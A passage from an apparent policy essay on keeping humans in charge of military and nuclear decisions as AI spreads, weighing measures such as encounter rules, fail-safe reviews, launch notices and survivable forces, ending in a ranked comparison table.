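A state can test whether a rival's software follows the rules without reading the code, by watching how it behaves in each encounter. If a program that ignored the rules would visibly break one once in every 20 encounters on average, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 encounters without a breach. Two fleets that met once a week would therefore have fairly good evidence after 14 months without a breach. A new version of the software would restart the count, and good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of the settings a navy would use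 in a war.

Formal talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly by comparison. In November 2026, after opposition from big arms producers including the United States and Russia, states settled for a weak compromise that left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In June they had held the first UN exchange on military AI in general, a three-day informal meeting that Klare describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Two navies that both want to avoid collisions don't need to wait for either process, since the 1972 agreement was bilateral and sailors largely negotiated it.

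### What a state can do alone

The simplest unilateral step is to publish the rules. The United States publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 Congress wrote into law, as a statement of policy, that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A law is harder to reverse than a press statement, and a rival would probably hear about the debate over reversing it. But officials can waive a published rule or describe it inaccurately, as the confusion over keeping a human in the loop has shown, so the rule reassures a rival only about as much as the rival trusts the government to follow it.

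Publishing test standards addresses a slightly different fear, that the rival is rushing unreliable systems into service. If a state published how long it tests a system and under what conditions, its rivals would have less reason to skip their own tests. Publishing the results would show an enemy where a system fails, but a state could publish the procedure and keep the results secret, as aircraft regulators and manufacturers partly do. However, Hegseth's memo on speed would make any American test standard look less firm than before.

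The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that a state's own nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The first American review began in 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked a panel led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to look for ways that a weapon could go off without proper orders. Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Most of the findings are secret, so it is hard to say how much the reviews have achieved.

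The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold such reviews with AI in mind. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers don't understand the models.

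Of the measures here, only a review could catch delegation that nobody decided on. Reviewers could ask how often officers had overruled the software in the past year, how long they took over each assessment, and what happens if they do nothing. If officers had never overruled it, took four seconds each time, and the process went ahead when they did nothing, the state would learn that it had automated a decision without meaning to.

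A secret review is a very weak signal to a rival, though, and a government can't publish the weaknesses it finds without helping an attacker. It could announce that a review had taken place, name the panel and publish the questions, and two rivals could compare their questions without comparing the answers. This wouldn't prove anything, but a fail-safe review, unlike any of the pledges, makes a state safer even if nobody else believes in it.

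### Making speed matter less

All these measures are meant to change what a state believes or how much time it has. Survivable forces instead change what happens if its fears are correct. With submarines at sea, mobile missiles, spare command posts and clear rules of succession, a state can survive deciding slowly.

In the earlier example, a state that was 60% sure its rival had automated still automated after the rival's pledge, and held back only if the rival passed an inspection. A secure second strike doesn't change the 60%, but it raises the state's threshold for automating from 50% to 83%, so the state keeps people in charge without any help from its rival. It would do so even if the rival refused to make a pledge, and would automate only if the rival failed an inspection.

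Building forces that can survive an attack is expensive and slow. The US Navy's 12 new missile submarines will cost well over $100 billion, whereas a launch notice costs almost nothing. Survivable weapons can also alarm a rival, because a truck-mounted missile that is hard to destroy is still another missile that could be fired at it. Shelters, spare communications and protected command posts are less alarming because they can't be used to attack.

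Better AI surveillance could still expose survivable nuclear forces, and these forces don't help air-defence crews. States can make conventional forces more survivable by spreading aircraft over many airfields, using decoys and keeping repair teams ready, so that they can lose the first exchange without losing the war. This reduces the pressure to automate but doesn't remove it, and there is no such remedy for a ship's last line of defence.

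The two approaches reinforce each other. A state that can absorb a mistake has less to fear from letting a foreign officer into a warning centre, and it can also accept a rule that keeps its drones at a distance. States with few weapons and exposed leaders most need reassurance but are least able to take part. A richer rival that wanted them to keep people in charge might therefore do well not to threaten their ability to retaliate.

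The measures below are ranked by how much they do to remove a reason for automating, whether they can be checked in ordinary use, and whether they have worked before. The order is a judgement, and the measures in the middle are close together. Those that most directly address beliefs about a rival's automation rank near the bottom because those beliefs are so hard to check.

| Rank | Measure | Link it could break | Can the rival check it? | Record |
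|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survivable forces | The conclusion that human decisions are too slow or too exposed | It doesn't need to; the state protects itself | Strong for states with submarines at sea; little help to air defence |
| 2 | Launch notices | The same conclusion, by preventing some false alarms | Yes, at every launch | In use since 1988; Russia kept them in 2023; delivery failed in 1995 |
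| 3 | Rules for encounters | The same conclusion, by giving crews time and distance | Yes, by watching behaviour, but only in peacetime | Good between the US and Soviet navies, poor with China; untried for autonomous systems |
| 4 | Fail-safe reviews | A state's own delegation, especially if unintended | Hardly at all | At least one full American review; findings mostly secret |
| 5 | Hotlines | The conclusion that there is no time to ask | Partly; the other side answers or it doesn't | Useful in 1967; China declined a call in 2023 |
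| 6 | Shared warning | The same conclusion, after a false alarm | Partly; an attacker could falsify its data | Worked for a few weeks in 1999–2000; the permanent centre never opened |
| 7 | Published doctrine and test standards | The belief that the rival has automated or is rushing | The text, but not whether forces follow it | American rules are public but disputed |
| 8 | Pledges of human control | The belief that the rival has automated | No | Four of the five recognised nuclear states have made one; no known effect on automation |
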